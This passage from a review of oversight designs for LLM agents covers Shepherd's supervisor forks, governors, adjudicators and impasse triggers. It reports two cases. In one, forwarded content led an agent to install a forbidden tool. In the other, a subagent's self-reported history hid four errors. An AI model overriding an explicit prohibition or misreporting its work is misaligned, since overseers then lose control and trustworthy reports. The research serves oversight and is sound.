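GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so it is hard to predict how the method would perform with real tools. The recovery rates Vuddanti and colleagues report for errors not on the list match those in the main test to within rounding, so they add little evidence that the method works on unfamiliar failures.

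The selection rule always finds a nearest example, even if nothing on the list resembles the failure. Setting a maximum distance would let the harness ask a person about unfamiliar errors. Unlike Soar, which can test an operator on a copy of the problem inside a substate, PALADIN has no protected branch for trying a remedy. According to Fan and Lan, it also lacks a safe way to turn a successful recovery into a reusable rule.

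### Shepherd: a branch that can be discarded

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that provides such a branch. It lets one agent supervise others by copying, rewinding and changing their runs. A fork copies a supervised agent along with its files and running processes. The supervisor can let the copy continue and then merge its changes into the original or discard them. Forking took about 0.14 seconds, whether the agent's environment occupied 42 megabytes or 5.8 gigabytes.

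Shepherd records each action twice, once when the worker requests it and once when the result arrives. A supervisor can read the request for a destructive command and discard the branch before the command changes the original files. Shepherd can also roll back file changes, and it can reverse database writes if the developer has supplied a way to do so. But it can only record an email, which takes effect as soon as the worker sends it.

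A saved run is also less repeatable than the word "replay" suggests. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) separates seven claims that people make with the word, and distinguishes replays that use the recorded result of a call from those that make the call again. If a supervisor rewinds a worker and lets it continue, the model may choose differently and a website may have changed, so one successful rerun does not prove that the supervisor's correction caused the success.

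The team tested live supervision on 479 pairs of software features. Two Claude Haiku 4.5 workers each built one feature while a stronger model watched both records. The supervisor could send guidance, restart one worker from a copy of the other's work, or discard a stuck worker.

| Set-up | Pairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers exchanging messages | 28.8% | 19.8 minutes |
| Two workers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as supervisor | 45.3% | 21.2 minutes |
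| Two workers and Claude Opus 4.7 as supervisor | 54.7% | 24.2 minutes |
| One worker building both features | 57.2% | 28.4 minutes |

Supervision nearly doubled the success rate, but one Haiku agent working alone still did slightly better. The supervised pairs saved time but required a second, more capable model. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of Shepherd's branches from the benefit of a stronger model's advice, and the supervisor mostly just sent guidance.

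The supervisor could discard a worker mid-run, so it had some authority over stopping. Fan and Lan's finding that no reviewed system gives a live diagnosis this authority therefore seems too broad. However, Shepherd has no defined event, comparable to Soar's impasse, that calls in the supervisor. The supervising model checks every few seconds and decides what counts as trouble.

Shepherd can also help an agent system learn from failures after a run. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had a model propose changes to a workflow, each with examples it should fix and others it must not make worse. The software restarted the recorded runs at the first step that the change would affect. On one programming benchmark, the share of problems solved rose from 31% to 51%. The second set of examples guards against overgeneral lessons like the one Soar's missionaries program learned. These lessons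 come from reviewing batches of finished runs, whereas Soar saves a rule as soon as a substate produces a result.

### Keeping a commitment outside the prompt

Researchers have also rebuilt the BDI model's intentions. Fan and Lan describe a conversational agent for child helpline training in which a rule-based BDI controller surrounds the language model's components. The agent's beliefs, goals and plans are explicit, so the model's next reply does not by itself change what the agent is trying to do. They rate the system E1 and D3, but these ratings describe its design and don't measure how well it trains people. The system's rules for reconsidering a goal apply only to its own domain.

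A general agent could need such a record because it may drift from the user's goal over a long run or settle too early on a consistent but wrong approach. Fan and Lan propose storing the goal, the reason for it, the current plan, the events that should prompt reconsideration, and who may change what. For the failing invoice test, the record could let the agent try another debugging method but require the user's approval to change the rounding rule. MIDCA did not distinguish between such changes when its meta level replaced the requested tower with a weaker one.

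Fan and Lan express the division of authority in two steps. The model makes a proposal pₜ, and separate software, the governor G, selects the action:

aₜ = G(xₜ, pₜ).

The state xₜ includes the goal, the remaining budget, the estimated uncertainty and any recovery in progress. It could also include a person's order to stop, in which case the governor would block any further action the model proposed.

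*L3M* (2026), which appeared in October, after the review closed, implements part of this division. When an agent passes work to other agents, their permissions and budgets can only shrink. Human review depends on whether an action can be undone, so people focus on irreversible effects. This rule does not help when an agent is stuck in a loop of reversible actions, such as making and undoing the same edit.

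### Constructing the trigger

Soar needs no separate impasse detector because its preferences are explicit. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software selects one. This almost always produces an action, even when the model lacks the knowledge to justify it.

A model's probabilities are an unreliable substitute for preferences. A model might split its probability evenly between two wordings of the same command, even though the choice between them doesn't matter. It might also give 99% to inserting a special case for the invoice test, which would leave the conflict between the test and the specification unresolved and impossible to detect from the probabilities.

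*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real case of a hidden conflict. An agent had been told generally to be resourceful and specifically not to install a certain tool. It had acknowledged the second instruction, but no software enforced it. After someone forwarded ordinary content that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent acted on that instruction. A Soar designer could have encoded the two instructions as a requirement and a prohibition of the same operator, which would have produced a constraint failure. The language model resolved the conflict without producing any event that a supervisor could have noticed.

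Designers therefore have to construct the trigger, and each method detects different problems:

| Trigger | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error, as in PALADIN | The agent cannot carry out its chosen action | A wrong action that succeeds |
| A check fails after a step, as in GraSP | The step did not have the required effect | Effects that the check does not cover |
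| Several actions pass a calibrated threshold, as in KnowNo | Something like a tie | A confident wrong choice |
| Fixed rules do not approve a proposal | A conflict with the rules | Problems that the rules do not describe |
| A second model reads the record, as in Shepherd | Any problem that the model recognises | Any problem that it misjudges |

The fourth method provides the clearest point for oversight. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), an adjudicator receives the current state and a proposed action, then approves, rejects or escalates it. Only the adjudicator can approve changes, and all changes pass through it in order. The language model can still propose something in every situation, but the agent can't act without approval, however fluent the proposal. People must describe the domain and its rules in advance, which is easier for a payment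 system than for open-ended programming.

### What architecture researchers propose

Some of the researchers behind Soar are studying conflicts that nobody has described in advance. In 2025, Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird looked in LLM systems for design patterns that recur across older cognitive architectures. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, then asked what an agent must know when no available action satisfies all its rules and goals. They propose five steps:

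1. Recognise that the conflict is new.
2. Identify its type, such as contradictory rules, too little time or missing information.
3. Decide which further facts about the situation matter.
4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and select one.
5. Carry it out and check whether the conflict is resolved.

Simulations of an autonomous ship illustrate the steps. In one, the ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor fell overboard 5 to 15 nautical miles back. It has enough fuel to backtrack about 10 miles and still reach port. A policy that weighs the value of the rescue against the value of returning sometimes turns the ship back toward port after spotting the sailor. Most people would consider this wrong, because spotting someone creates a duty to rescue them. A policy that always completes the rescue after spotting the sailor performed nearly as well in 1,000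 simulations.

Much like a language model, the weighing policy always scores one option higher, so nothing signals that the ship is about to break a duty. The conflict becomes visible only if the agent represents the duty separately.

In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the agent can protect only one. This resembles a tie in Soar. Ranking duties by importance does not help, because all four attacks trigger the same duty. The agent does best by combining each ship's likely ransom with its own chance of reaching that ship in time. But if it ignores a recent memo about some ships now having water cannons, it may protect a ship that could have defended itself.

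Jones and colleagues conclude that an agent facing a new conflict should often first decide how to frame the problem, which requires metacognition during the run. They analyse what knowledge this would take but do not build an LLM agent that does it. Their first step, which they compare to detecting inputs unlike those in training, also still lacks a trigger. None of the five steps has the agent refer the decision to a person, though the second would be a natural place for it.

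Researchers differ on where such metacognition belongs. Laird and his co-authors have proposed adding it to the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what many cognitive architectures share. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) reports that this proposal uses the model's existing modules, but recommends a separate layer for LLM agents, in which a monitor follows the run and a controller intervenes. The choice resembles the one between Soar's single cycle and MIDCA's two cycles.

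Evidence about current models favours a separate controller, at least for oversight. Upreti and colleagues cite findings that a model's stated confidence correlates with whether it is right, but that models can fail to use such signals when choosing actions. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report conflicting results in *Metacognition in LLMs* on how well models judge themselves, and note that many studies use "metacognition" to describe simple prompts to reflect and revise. If a model has a useful signal but does not act on it, the harness can use the signal to pause the run.

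### Do stronger models need this structure?

A stronger model may detect a conflict, compare several options and request the user's input without any special software. Extra structure can even reduce its performance. Lewis's full harness lost its advantage once the prompt had enough room, and GPT-6 Astra won more cooking games alone than with LoopRoute. In Yu and colleagues' test, a single worker outperformed the supervised pairs. On this view, designers should let models develop their own methods, because structures built for today's weaknesses will soon be obsolete.

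*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that such a hands-off approach sacrifices interpretability and ignores what researchers already know about which designs suit which problems. That knowledge may become somewhat less useful as models improve. The interpretability argument is more durable, because a person who wants to interrupt an agent has to know what state it is in.

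*Harness as a Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which a capable model's own design hid a subagent's errors. The model, running in a minimal harness, wrote a program that gave tasks to subagents and submitted their answers. Following its guidance, it asked each subagent to write and return a history of its own work. In one task, the answer passed, but the history left out all four errors the subagent had run into and gave the impression that there had been nothing to do. A record kept by the harness would have included the errors, however capable the subagent was.

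Whether an agent needs a particular mechanism is still an empirical question. Fan and Lan propose testing each mechanism with the same model, tools and budget, then removing its parts one at a time. One version would log impasses without acting on them, and another would act but learn nothing. They would reject the full impasse mechanism if simple retries recovered from as many failures. For oversight, the comparison should also count how often each version stops or asks before a harmful action, since agents that complete the same number of tasks can differ greatly in how often they do so.
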